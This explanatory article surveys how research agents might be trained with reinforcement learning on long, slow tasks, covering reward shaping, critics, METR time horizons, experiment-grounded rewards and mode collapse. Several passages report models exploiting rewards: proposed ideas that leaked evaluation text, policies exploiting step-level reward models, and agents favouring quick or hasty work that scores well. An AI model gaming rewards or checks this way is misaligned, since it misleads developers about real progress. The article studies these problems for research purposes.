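OpenAI's web-research agent, Deep Research, can generate millions of tokens for one query. OpenAI said at launch that it trained the agent on real-world tasks requiring a browser and Python, using the same reinforcement learning methods as for o1, its first reasoning model. It said Deep Research builds on o1's reasoning capabilities to take on problems from work and everyday life.

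Lambert's view that OpenAI trained the component skills separately is based on this wording. In Interconnects, he infers that the model's long-running behaviour came from prompting and letting it run for longer, rather than from a reward for the final report. He thinks developers probably trained coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex in a similar way.

The announcement is weak evidence for this. The passage Lambert quotes gives no task lengths, and a real-world task that needs a browser could be a single lookup or a complete report. Lambert also suspects that training on longer tasks is already failing, or that developers don't know how to set up rewards that make a model better at them. Companies might therefore train on component skills because they have no alternative, which wouldn't show that those skills are enough.

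If an agent does need some long training, Lambert suggests preparing the first episodes by hand for the model to learn from. He says OpenAI did this for o1 and that it took a long time. He thinks such examples would help, but it is unclear whether they would prepare a model for extensive reinforcement learning. Greenblatt is more hopeful about doing without long episodes. He expects developers generally won't be able to train agents on tasks as expensive as the ones people will give them, but writes that transfer from smaller tasks "might not be that hard".

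### Skills that may exist only at length

The software engineer Steve Newman gives the case against in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, which compares two projects he helped to lead. Three people built Writely, the forerunner of Google Docs, in about four months. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fixed problems as they arose. Scalyr, a system for analysing computer logs, took about 100 person-years over a decade. Newman had to look through a month of faults to find one change that would prevent a whole category. When the company lost its largest customer, he and his colleagues spent months choosing a new direction and several years carrying it out. He thinks the habits that worked for Writely would often have hindered the work on Scalyr.

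Newman adds that finishing a subtask teaches whoever does it something about the project. Twenty small lessons from different parts of the work may lead someone to rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does each subtask and then loses its memory, nobody accumulates those lessons. Better notes would help, but only if the agents recognised which details would matter later.

One reader who works on language models replied that research projects in that field usually last three or four months, rarely more than nine, and that even the longer ones split easily into smaller parts. The skills needed for a 100-person-year project may therefore matter less there. Newman also learned those skills from a handful of large projects, so his experience does not suggest that an agent would need thousands of long episodes to learn them.

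The objection is strongest for decisions whose consequences take a long time to appear. Choosing a research question may take an afternoon, but months can pass before anyone knows whether it was a good choice, and shortening the task does not shorten that wait. Developers can train an agent on smaller choices, such as which experiment to run in the next hour, and hope that the judgment carries over. Greenblatt doubts this because he finds that agents' judgment does not transfer well between fields and improves more slowly than their other abilities.

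Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Designing an evaluation need not take weeks, so models' poor judgment may be a problem on tasks of any length.

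Abandoning a failing direction is easier to practise, because short tasks have dead ends too. For example, an agent might spend ten minutes on the wrong explanation for a bug. But an agent trained on one-hour tasks may learn to give up after a few failures, which would be a mistake in a project where the first month normally produces no results.

Teaching an agent to catch early mistakes is even harder with short tasks. If an agent mislabels some data in the first week, every later result may be wrong but look plausible. A short episode usually ends before such damage appears, so the agent gets no reward for going back to check. Developers could instead start episodes partway through a long project, giving the agent records that contain a planted mistake and rewarding it for finding the mistake. Each episode might then take an hour. But someone would still have to run the original projects,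 and developers can plant only the kinds of mistakes they think of.

### What a months-long time horizon would mean

If METR's measurements reached several months, that would not necessarily mean that agents could do months of research. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who co-wrote METR's original paper, says the measure is meant to factor out expertise and get closer to the number of actions a task requires. One of the easiest tasks is to pick the file most likely to contain a password. One of the hardest in the original set, at about eight hours, is to repair a neural network after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the numbers it uses to represent words.

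In January, METR (2026) published a note by another author of the paper on common misreadings of these figures. A time horizon measures the human labour an AI can replace, not how long the AI can work alone, and AI systems are usually much faster than people at the tasks they can do. An agent with a one-month horizon might finish its work in a day, without ever having waited a month for a result and then revised its plan.

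The tasks were also self-contained, while most months-long human projects require collaboration. METR gives the example that an AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or it might be able to do the whole project alone. None of the tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person, so the measurement could not distinguish the two. METR also warns that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and that horizons for tasks that involve seeing and operating a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

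METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which should make its measurements more informative about research, but they still can't show whether short training was enough. According to the January note, developers can train on anything a computer can grade, so a longer time horizon may come partly from training on longer tasks or on tasks that resemble the test.

### A prediction that separates the two views

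A controlled comparison would be more informative. A developer could take two copies of a model, train one on tasks of up to an hour, and test both on tasks ten or a hundred times as long, with the same tools, prompts and running time. If short tasks are enough, the trained copy should do clearly better on the long tasks too. If long projects depend on skills that can be learned only on long projects, the trained copy's advantage should shrink as the tasks lengthen, and a third copy trained on long tasks should overtake it. The test tasks would have to contain early decisions that affect everything after them, because a series of a hundred unrelated one-hour jobs would test only whether the agent can repeat what it practised.

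## The case for rewarding progress before the result is known

A third group of researchers accepts that real results come late but thinks an agent can learn before they arrive. A supervisor who notices that a student's experiment has no control group says so right away instead of waiting for the thesis. If developers can score the early stages of a project well enough, an agent could learn from its first week of work before the project ends.

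Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He said that with the usual method, an agent learns nothing from a long task until it has produced a solution and someone has graded it. But a chess player who loses a piece knows immediately that something went wrong. Similarly, an agent that explores an approach for a thousand steps and finds it unpromising could immediately get a signal about its decision to try it.

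### Measuring, predicting and judging

Suppose an agent is looking for better ways to train a large language model, and a full test of each idea takes a month. Developers could measure something early, such as the model's error after one day of training. A critic or an outcome predictor could estimate the final error from the plan and the first day's logs. Or a judge could read the code and the experimental design and rate the work.

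These substitutes can go wrong in different ways. The one-day error is measured directly, but ideas that lead after a day may not lead after a month. A prediction estimates the final result itself but may be wrong, especially for ideas unlike those the predictor learned from, which are the kind a research agent is supposed to produce. A judge can notice problems that measurements miss, such as an unfair comparison, but may reward qualities that good papers tend to have even if those qualities don't lead to better results.

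Medicine has long experience with this problem. A trial may need years to show whether a drug helps patients live longer, so researchers often use a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measure such as blood pressure. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when this is safe. The surrogate *S* must help predict the true outcome *T*, and for any treatment *Z*,

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

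The criterion requires that, once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing which treatment the patient received does not help us predict the outcome. It fails if the treatment also affects the outcome in ways that don't involve the surrogate.

Heart-attack patients with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats. But in a trial that counted deaths, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

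How well an early score predicts a research agent's final result depends on what the agent's policy does. Suppose that half of the current policy's training runs have a low error after one day, that 70% of those end well, and that runs with a higher one-day error never do. The real success rate is 35%. Developers then reward a low one-day error, and the agent learns to cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters) very early, which often lowers the error at once but slows later progress. Now 90% of runs have a low one-day error, up from 50%, but only 30% of those end well, so the real success rate has fallen to 27%.

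The 70% figure was correct when developers measured it, but every update changes the policy and so amounts to a new treatment. Developers who train on early scores, predictions or judgments therefore need to keep finishing some projects to check that these still predict the result.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Even an accurate measure of progress can mislead an agent if developers simply add it to the reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, 1999) cites a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. The program earned a bonus whenever it moved closer and lost nothing when it moved away, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start.

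Their remedy is *potential-based reward shaping*. Developers choose a function Φ, the potential, that gives every state a number, for example an estimate of how promising a project looks. The bonus for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ is

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here *γ* is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* = 1, the bonus is the change in potential, so an agent that goes backwards loses the bonus it earned for that progress. The potential must be zero at the end of every episode. The table shows the bonuses for a three-step project.

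| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduce the existing method | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Run a small pilot | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Run the full test and finish | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |

The bonuses add up to −0.2. If the real reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the agent's total is 0.8 or −0.2. The last step takes back the provisional credit, so the two totals differ only by the real reward. A project that looked more promising along the way, with its potential rising to 0.6 and then 0.9, would get bonuses of +0.4, +0.3 and −0.9, which also add up to −0.2. Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting value affects the sum. Since every route from the same start gets the same total adjustment, the best policy stays the best, even if the potential is badly wrong.

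Fixed bonuses for milestones lack this guarantee. Suppose success earns 1 and each milestone earns 0.3. A careful approach succeeds 60% of the time and passes no milestones, while a hasty one succeeds 20% of the time and passes two. The careful approach earns 0.6 on average and the hasty one 0.8, so training favours the worse research. With the potential-based bonuses, the careful approach would earn 0.4 and the hasty one 0. Milestone rewards, which Zhou and colleagues use for machine-learning engineering, are safer when every successful approach has to pass the same milestones.

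In plain GRPO, potential-based bonuses would have no effect. All the attempts in a group start from the same state, so the bonuses lower each attempt's total reward by the same 0.2, and subtracting the group's average cancels the change. The bonuses matter when the training software credits each turn (one stretch of reasoning, a tool call and its output) separately. A turn's credit is then the final reward minus the potential before that turn. If the attempt succeeds and the final reward is 1, a turn that started at a potential of 0.2 gets a credit of 0.8, and one that started at 0.7 gets 0.3.

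Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *TIPS* on agents that answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Their potential is the logarithm of the probability that a frozen copy of the model would answer correctly given what the agent has found so far. A search that turns up the key fact raises this probability and earns a bonus. They added the bonuses to proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that uses a critic.

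The table gives the share of questions that a model with 7 billion parameters answered correctly, averaged over seven sets of questions.

| Reward used with PPO | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Final answer only | 37.3% |
| Potential-based bonuses (main experiment) | 41.7% |
| Bonuses for new highs in the potential, with no charge for setbacks | 35.2% |
| Fixed bonus for each search that worked | 29.5% |

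The two schemes with no penalty for going backwards did worse than no bonuses at all, much as the bicycle example suggests. When Xie and colleagues also gave a fixed bonus for retrieving text that contained the answer, training of the 7-billion-parameter model often collapsed. Potential-based bonuses improved all five models they tried, by 7% to 34% relative to PPO alone, and used about 12% more computation.

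The guarantee concerns the best possible policy, which a real training run may never find. In one comparison, moderate bonuses helped all three models but large ones lowered one model's score by 3.4%, although in theory the size of the bonuses should not matter. The source of the potential mattered even more. Replacing the frozen copy with a different model lowered the 7-billion-parameter agent's score from 41.7% to 30% or less.

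The guarantee also requires the potential to be zero at the end of every episode. Xie and colleagues say that subtracting a constant achieves this, but no single constant works if episodes end with different potentials. Unless the final potential is set to zero, the agent keeps it as extra reward. This probably does little harm in their task, because a high final potential means the agent has found evidence for the right answer. At the end of a research project, it might only mean that the work looks promising.

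A larger obstacle for research is that calculating this potential requires the right answer. Developers know that answer when an agent repeats past work, but not when it attempts something new. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) removes this requirement by grouping the agent's own final answers by meaning and treating each group as a possible outcome. This method performed better than others that don't use a known answer, and nearly as well as one that does. Its drawback is that attempts can agree because they share a mistake.

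*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) uses a more direct measure, on the grounds that a model's probabilities may be unreliable. After each search, a second model writes an answer from the evidence so far, and the searching agent's reward is the change in the answer's score. A research agent could similarly write up its findings every week, but someone would still need a way to score the write-ups.

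Scoring each step can also help when every attempt in a group fails, which leaves GRPO with no training signal. *IG-Search* (2026) provides one by rewarding each search query for the information it adds. On short tasks, the method scored a modest 1.6 percentage points higher than the best baseline that rewarded whole episodes, and it added about 6% to training time. All these methods address sparse rewards. Potential-based credit still includes the final reward, so an agent can't use it in full until the task ends.

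### Critics and learning before the end

With a critic, the agent can learn from a step before the project ends. Suppose the critic estimates a new project's chance of success at 0.30, then raises the estimate to 0.45 after the agent runs a pilot. The training software can treat the difference, +0.15, as the advantage of running the pilot and update the policy that day. The software also moves the critic's earlier estimate from 0.30 towards 0.45. Using a later estimate to correct an earlier one is called *bootstrapping*. When the project ends, the real result corrects the last estimate, and over many projects these corrections spread back to the earlier ones.

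The +0.15 is the same as a shaping bonus that uses the critic's estimate as the potential. But shaping eventually adds the real result to the same episode's reward, while bootstrapping changes the policy before anyone knows the result. If the critic was wrong, the agent has already learned from the error by the time the result arrives.

*Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026) recommends critics for tasks that last weeks. Ross and Chengxi Taylor lead General Reasoning, a London reinforcement learning company. In their experience, training usually tolerates episodes that are up to eight updates out of date. Even at that limit, a training run as long as Faraday's would take about 20 years with three-month episodes. A critic lets training continue while episodes are still running, but developers have to train a second model, and the policy picks up its errors. Taylor and Taylor present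 this as a trade-off and give no results for weeks-long tasks.

Those errors can build up. Suppose a project takes 100 decisions and the critic learns each estimate from the next one. If every step adds an overestimate of 0.01, the first estimate is too high by 1, which is the full difference between failure and success. Errors in both directions would partly cancel, but in *Q-learning*, a common bootstrapping method, each estimate depends on the next action with the highest estimated value. That action often ranks highest because the model has overestimated it.

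*Q-learning is not yet scalable* (Seohong Park, 2025) argues that this is why Q-learning struggles with tasks of more than about 100 meaningful decisions. Park and colleagues tested Q-learning and other standard methods on difficult simulated robot tasks, with up to a thousand times the usual amount of data. None of them solved all the tasks, and larger models and longer training did not help. Only shortening the chain of estimates helped substantially, for example by letting several real steps pass before using the next estimate. With ten real steps between estimates, the error in the example above would fall from 1 to 0.1.

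Park expects methods such as PPO to be affected much less, because they don't depend strictly on one-step estimates, though their updates are noisier. This remedy is awkward for slow research, because letting more real steps pass means waiting longer. But the errors grow with the number of estimates in the chain, not the number of days, and a three-month laboratory project with five major decisions has a short chain.

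The problem for such a project is instead that a critic needs finished projects to learn from. Developers may be able to reuse old ones. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic on episodes from 20 earlier training runs of software-repair agents. They argue that a critic trained alongside the policy is unstable because it must keep adjusting to new behaviour, and that developers usually discard it afterwards.

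When Peng and colleagues' critic chose the best of several attempts by a new agent, the share of successful repairs rose from 69.7% to 73.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. This shows that some of what a critic learns from old agents can apply to a new one. But the critic ranked finished attempts, which is easier than judging a project halfway through, and Peng and colleagues have not yet used it to train an agent.

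### Why most reasoning models of 2025 did without step scores

However, DeepSeek's R1, the best-known open reasoning model of 2025, used neither a critic nor a *step-level reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. DeepSeek's paper on R1 explains why. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Human labels are too expensive to collect at scale, and automatic ones were not good enough. The policy also learned to exploit step-level reward models, and retraining them took extra resources.

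DeepSeek gave a related reason for dropping the critic. In a long answer, the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial answer is a poor guide to the final reward. When Patel raised this objection, Sutskever replied that it showed a lack of faith in deep learning. He expected developers to use critics in the future, though he thought they could get the same results more slowly without them.

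Experience with mathematics may not settle whether to reward intermediate steps in research. Checking a final answer in mathematics takes seconds, so an imperfect step score can save little time, but it could save a great deal in a three-month project.

But good step scores are also harder to get in research. According to Zhang, step-level methods have worked for reasoning when a model can branch from a partial solution and a computer can check where each branch leads. For example, a developer can have a model continue from the same half-finished proof 16 times and count how often it reaches the right answer. If 12 attempts succeed, the half-finished proof is worth about 0.75. Doing the same halfway through a month-long experiment would take 16 more experiments of two weeks each, and nobody can return a cell culture to an earlier state. Zhang finds that researchers working on agents' tasks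 are pushed towards methods that assign credit afterwards, because developers often cannot restore an earlier state or check a single step.

### Turn-by-turn credit in the Faraday project

Falck and colleagues used such a method to train Faraday, their agent for replicating machine-learning papers. After each episode, a judge based on GPT-5.5 gives the work an overall score and assigns every turn a weight for its share of the credit. The training software multiplies the episode's advantage by these weights. It first rescales them so that

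Σ *u*ₖ*n*ₖ = Σ *n*ₖ

where *u*ₖ is the weight of turn *k* and *n*ₖ is its number of tokens. The average weight per token is therefore 1, and the judge can move credit between turns without increasing the total.

Suppose an episode has an advantage of +1 and three turns of 100, 300 and 600 tokens, which the judge weights at 3, 1 and 0.5. The weights multiplied by their token counts sum to 900. There are 1,000 tokens, so the software multiplies each weight by 1,000/900, to get 3.33, 1.11 and 0.56. A token in the first turn then has six times as much influence on the update as one in the last. If the advantage were −1, the same weights would penalise tokens in the first turn most. A low weight can remove most of the penalty for a good turn in a bad episode, but the method cannot reward that turn.

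Across more than 577,000 turns, the judge gave most weight to the early and middle parts of episodes and to turns in which Faraday delegated work to a coding agent. This is plausible, since early choices shape what follows. Testing whether those turns decided the outcome would require replaying episodes with single turns changed.

The main evidence for the weights is the collapse described earlier, which followed their removal late in training, whereas the reward kept rising when they were left in place. Just before the collapse, the policy's choice of tokens became much more random and then much less so. The comparison suggests that the weights kept late training stable. But they were removed from a run that had been using them, so it doesn't show that an agent needs them from the start or learns faster with them. Falck and colleagues had also given every turn equal credit for the first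 489 updates without such a collapse.

Xie and colleagues tried a similar idea on their search agents and found no benefit. Their judge scored every search from 0 to 2 for correctness, efficiency and clarity, and they combined these scores with the reward for the final answer. The agent answered 28.2% of questions correctly, compared with 28.5% for GRPO without the judge. They suspect that the judge's scores were noisy and reflected superficial features of the text.

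The two judges had different information. Xie and colleagues' judge was a frozen model of the same family and size as the agent, and it saw only the question, the searches and their results. Faraday's judge was a far larger model with ten minutes to inspect the whole episode, run the code and compare the result with the original figure. *CriticSearch* (2025) also gives its judge the full episode and the correct answer before asking it to rate each search as good or bad, but a judge of new research would have no correct answer to consult.

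The methods also use the judge's output differently. Xie and colleagues added scores for individual searches to the training signal, so a search that only looked good could earn credit in a failed episode. Faraday's weights can only divide up the result set by the overall score. The tasks differed too, so the two experiments do not show which of these differences matters most.

Peng and colleagues gave credit for good work in failed episodes. They showed a language model a complete failed attempt at a software repair, including the test results, and asked it to estimate the chance of success at each step. They then trained the agent to imitate the steps where the estimate rose by at least 0.05 per step. This let them use parts of about 32,500 failed attempts.

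In 98.9% of cases, the estimates rose at first and then fell, which reportedly shows that they match real progress well. But this pattern is weak evidence that the model found the step where things went wrong, because a model given the failed result would likely end with a low estimate anyway.

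## What agents learn when real experiments are the reward

If developers could wait for real results, they could reward each idea by how well it worked when tried, without needing a critic or a judge to estimate that. Researchers have tested this approach with machine-learning experiments that finish in minutes or hours. Agents do learn from such results, but in the most direct test they seem to have learned mainly to propose experiments that run without errors.

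### Training a model on the results of its ideas

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, trained a model to propose ways of improving language models, using the result of a real experiment as the reward for each idea. The model describes an idea in plain language, and an automated executor tests it. The executor has a language model write ten versions of the code changes, allows up to two revisions of any version that doesn't fit the existing program, and keeps the first that fits. It then finds available chips, runs the experiment and returns the score. Training changes only the model that proposes ideas.

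Si and colleagues built two environments. In the pretraining environment, the model tries to improve a program that trains a small language model, with 124 million parameters, on web text. The task comes from a public contest to reach a fixed error in the shortest time. They instead gave every run 25 minutes, so that all experiments would take equally long, and set the reward to 1 divided by the final error. In the post-training environment, the model tries to improve a GRPO program that teaches mathematics to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each run again has a fixed time, and the reward is the best accuracy the small model reaches on a set of test problems. In both environments, an idea whose code fails earns 0.

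Even these rewards could be exploited. In early development, several ideas let the small model see the text it was supposed to predict, so Si and colleagues froze the evaluation settings and had the model predict one token at a time in the final test.

Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, was trained with standard GRPO. Each update compared 128 pretraining ideas tested on 1,024 chips, or 256 post-training ideas tested on 256 chips.

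| Environment | Rounds of training | Average reward at the start | Average reward at the end | Reward of the unmodified program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post-training | 40 | 0.253 | 0.343 | 0.480 |
| Pretraining | 68 | 0.194 | 0.246 | 0.307 |

The average rose in both environments, but the best idea in each round fluctuated without improving. Si and colleagues also used the executor to guide an evolutionary search, in which a model repeatedly varies and combines the best ideas so far. Within ten rounds, the search raised post-training accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. It used stronger models than Qwen3-30B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

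Even after training, the average idea scored below the program it was meant to improve. Failures count as zero, so the average depends heavily on how many ideas run at all. The whole gain for pretraining ideas, from 0.194 to 0.246, could have come from fewer failures. If every idea that ran had only matched the original program, those averages would correspond to 63% and 80% of ideas running.

Si and colleagues give a similar explanation. Ideas that followed long reasoning failed more often, probably because they were more complicated, and the model's reasoning quickly became shorter during training. The model also settled on a few simple ideas. In the first pretraining round, 51 of the 128 ideas either swapped one standard method of rescaling the network's internal values for another or averaged the network's parameters over recent checkpoints. In the last round, 119 did.

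The reward scale probably helps explain why the best idea didn't improve in pretraining. Working code that only matched the original program earned 0.307, and the best pretraining idea from the evolutionary search would earn 0.318. Matching the original therefore earned about 27 times as much as the further improvement of 0.011. The scale can't be the full explanation, because the post-training scale was far less lopsided and the best idea didn't improve there either.

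Si and colleagues tried three remedies in the post-training environment. They showed the model earlier ideas with their results, rewarded longer reasoning, and penalised ideas that resembled those of the previous round. The penalty kept the ideas varied, but none of the remedies clearly raised the scores. The researchers stopped these runs early, so the remedies may deserve a longer test.

*REI* (2026) reports the same narrowing in research on recommender systems, where standard reinforcement learning strengthened the model's initial preferences until a few kinds of idea dominated. Changing the formula that a system minimises during training can quickly improve its test score, while modelling a user's several interests may help less at first but more over time.

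The pretraining run needed about 8,700 experiments and up to 29,000 chip-hours. If each experiment had lasted a month, the run's 68 rounds would have taken more than five and a half years. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes rewards from running experiments as too expensive at scale and uses predicted results instead.

### Why rewarding the average narrows the range of ideas

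Standard reinforcement learning maximises the *expected return*, which is the average reward over many attempts. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this objective itself concentrates a policy on few outcomes, however well the agent explores. They analyse a simplified learner that chooses directly among outcomes. For any two outcomes *i* and *j*, they prove that

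d/d*t* log(*p*ᵢ / *p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

where *t* is training time, *p* is an outcome's current probability and *a* is its advantage. An outcome that the policy already chooses often gets more reinforcement than an equally good one that it chooses rarely.

Suppose ideas A and B both work and earn 1, while C fails and earns 0. The policy starts by choosing A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, so the average reward is 0.8. The last column shows the result of following the equation until failures have fallen to 2%.

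| Idea | Reward | Starting probability | Advantage | Probability × advantage | Later probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 50% | +0.2 | +0.10 | 73% |
| B | 1 | 30% | +0.2 | +0.06 | 25% |
| C | 0 | 20% | −0.8 | −0.16 | 2% |

A begins less than twice as likely as B and ends three times as likely, although the two are equally good. Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, which is a little too strong, because if all the outcomes earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities would not change. In the example, the drift slows as failures become rare, but research produces plenty of failed experiments, which keep the drift going.

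To fix this, they divide an outcome's reward by its share of the group. If a group of ten attempts had five As and three Bs, each with a reward of 1, each A would earn 2 and each B 3.33, so the As and the Bs would each earn 10 in total. They tested this on three kinds of puzzle with many valid answers. The share of valid answers that the trained model found rose from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures, and from 9.5% to 61% for rules of genetic interaction.

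Using the method for research would require deciding when two ideas count as the same. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) adapts the approach to outcomes that vary continuously. A larger limitation is that the method makes the probability of each outcome proportional to its reward. In the pretraining environment, the agent would propose an idea with a reward of 0.307 almost as often as one with a reward of 0.318. It would propose a wider range of ideas but show little extra preference for the best.

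### Rewarding the best attempt

A laboratory that tries 100 ideas may need only one to succeed. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, therefore replaced the average with an objective that gives high scores extra weight:

log E[*e*^(*βR*)]

*R* is the reward, E is the average over attempts, and *β* sets how strongly the objective favours the top scores. Suppose a safe approach always scores 0.5, and a risky one scores 0.9 one time in ten and 0.3 otherwise, for an average of 0.36. Dividing the objective by *β* puts it on the same scale as the rewards. With *β* = 1, the safe approach gets 0.5 and the risky one gets 0.38. With *β* = 10, the safe approach still gets 0.5 but the risky one gets 0.67, so training favours the risky approach.

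Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained an open model from OpenAI on one problem at a time, with 50 updates of 512 attempts each, for about $500 per problem. Attempts could start from the best earlier solutions instead of from scratch. One problem was a contest to write a fast program for an H100 chip, where the best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds. The researchers removed parts of the method in turn and recorded the best program from each run.

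| Training objective | Starts from earlier solutions? | Best running time (microseconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favours top scores, *β* adjusted during training | Yes | 1,203 |
| Favours top scores, *β* fixed | Yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Favours top scores, *β* adjusted during training | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| No training | No | 5,352 |

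When attempts could build on earlier solutions, training on the average reward cut the running time by only 4% compared with no training, while training to favour top scores cut it by 42%. When every attempt started from nothing, neither objective helped much. Si and colleagues' model also started every idea from the same original program, which may partly explain why its best ideas didn't improve. The table covers one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say more tuning might help the weaker versions.

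*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found much less benefit from training on a similar programming task. With plain GRPO, performance peaked after one or two updates and then declined. The study used 320 attempts instead of 25,600 and did not favour top scores, so its results are better evidence about standard training than about the new objective.

A less extreme approach is to reward any result that beats most earlier ones. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to choose which past experiment to build on and what to try next. Another model writes and runs the code. A result in the top 30% of scores so far gets a reward of 1. One below the top 30% that at least matches the starting program gets 0, a worse result gets −0.2, and a failure gets −0.5. Code that merely runs gets no positive reward,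 unlike in Si and colleagues' environments, and the score needed for a reward of 1 rises as results improve.

Training raised the model's average score from 0.72 to 1.01 on a set of machine-learning tasks, where 0 is the starting program's score and 1 is the best human result. On the three tasks where Juneja and colleagues compared reward rules, theirs averaged 1.03 and the best alternative 0.29. The model's ideas also stayed varied, with 6 to 10 types of strategy per task, which Juneja and colleagues credit to their sampling method. The model lists several ideas with probabilities, and a separate program draws one. Training on real results can therefore improve the best result without a collapse in variety. However, both Juneja and colleagues and Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained the model on the same problem it was trying to solve, so the training may not make it better at the next problem.

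Slow research makes these objectives harder to use. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that learning to maximise the best of *K* attempts is in general *K* times more demanding than learning to maximise the average. These objectives also reward luck. If 64 ideas are equally good and their measurements contain random error, the top one will score about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean on average, purely by chance. Repeating a measurement to check for luck is easy when it is a program's running time, but takes another month when it is a month-long experiment.

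### How quick experiments crowd out slow ones

The drift towards quick experiments described earlier can also cause developers to lose good ideas. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, a model with 3 billion parameters learned to write programs for machine-learning competitions. Many copies of the agent worked at once, and training used their results as they arrived. If the policy chooses an action with probability *π* and the action takes time Δ*t*, it produces about *πT*/Δ*t* results in time *T*. When the agent is equally likely to choose a one-second program and a ten-minute one, the quick program therefore produces 600 times as many results to train on. Slow programs may also reach the time limit and earn nothing.

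In one competition, the agent had to predict which online requests for free pizza would succeed. It settled on logistic regression, a simple statistical method that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64, though slower methods could do better.

The duration weighting mentioned earlier, called *duration-aware* updates, counts each ten-minute result 600 times as much as a one-second result to make up for there being fewer slow results. The training software divides each duration by the batch average to keep single updates from becoming too large. With this weighting, the agent found slower and better programs, such as ones using gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The weighting reduced the bias toward fast programs, but running times still tended to fall during training. The complete method, which also included partial credit and instructions to improve earlier programs,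 scored 0.663 on the pizza task, so the rise from 0.64 can't be attributed to duration weighting alone.

Without partial credit, a program that trains a good model but saves its predictions in the wrong place would get the same score as one that can't load the data. To track how far each program gets, a separate, unchanging copy of the agent's underlying model adds print statements to the agent's code, such as one that reports that the data has loaded. A failed program starts at −10 and gains 0.1 for each stage it reports. A program that works gets its real score, generally between −1 and 1. The agent doesn't write the print statements itself, because it could then learn to print them without doing the work.

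This avoids the problem with milestone bonuses described earlier, because a failed program can't score higher than a working one, however many stages it completes. On the three tasks shown, average scores rose and levelled off sooner with partial credit. Without it, training runs more often failed to produce any valid program.

Developers of large language models face a version of the same bias when they train on finished episodes while others are still running. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that short episodes dominate the first batches, and the model's developers discard some of them. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating extra episodes before the first update so that long ones have time to finish.

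Dropping slow episodes can reverse what the policy learns. *DORA* (2026) warns that dropping them distorts the advantages in GRPO. Suppose three projects finish in a day with scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and a fourth takes a week and scores 0.9. If the fourth is dropped, the average is 0.4, so training reinforces the project that scored 0.5. Including the fourth raises the average to 0.525, and training then discourages the project that scored 0.5.

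Si and colleagues avoided this bias by giving every run the same amount of time. But an idea that improves results only after 25 minutes of training would score badly under their rule, however large the improvement.

### Learning from laboratory results

Zitnik and colleagues describe feedback in biomedicine as sparse, delayed and noisy. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but accounts of AI revising a hypothesis after an experiment are still often anecdotal. Zitnik and colleagues envision scientists choosing the experiments while AI keeps checking hypotheses against the results and records which hypothesis led to each experiment. None of this requires changing a model's parameters.

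A limited search found no group that has trained a language-model research agent on the results of new laboratory experiments that the agent proposed. The search did not cover models built for protein design, where such work may exist.

In *WeightLoop* (2026), the closest case found, language models write programs that update the parameters of scientific prediction models after each set of measurements. The updated models then help choose the next experiments. Four prediction models made errors 5% to 19% smaller than when a standard training algorithm updated them using the same feedback. The measurements came from existing public data, including laboratory assays, weather records and simulations, so nobody had to wait for a new experiment.

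Other groups let agents learn without changing their parameters. The agent in *LabEvolver* (2026) controls a laboratory robot that pours liquids and adjusts the acidity of solutions. The agent saves its experience for later tasks. In *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), a robotic system called GALILEO searches for therapeutic peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, and uses its laboratory results to revise which targets and mechanisms it pursues.

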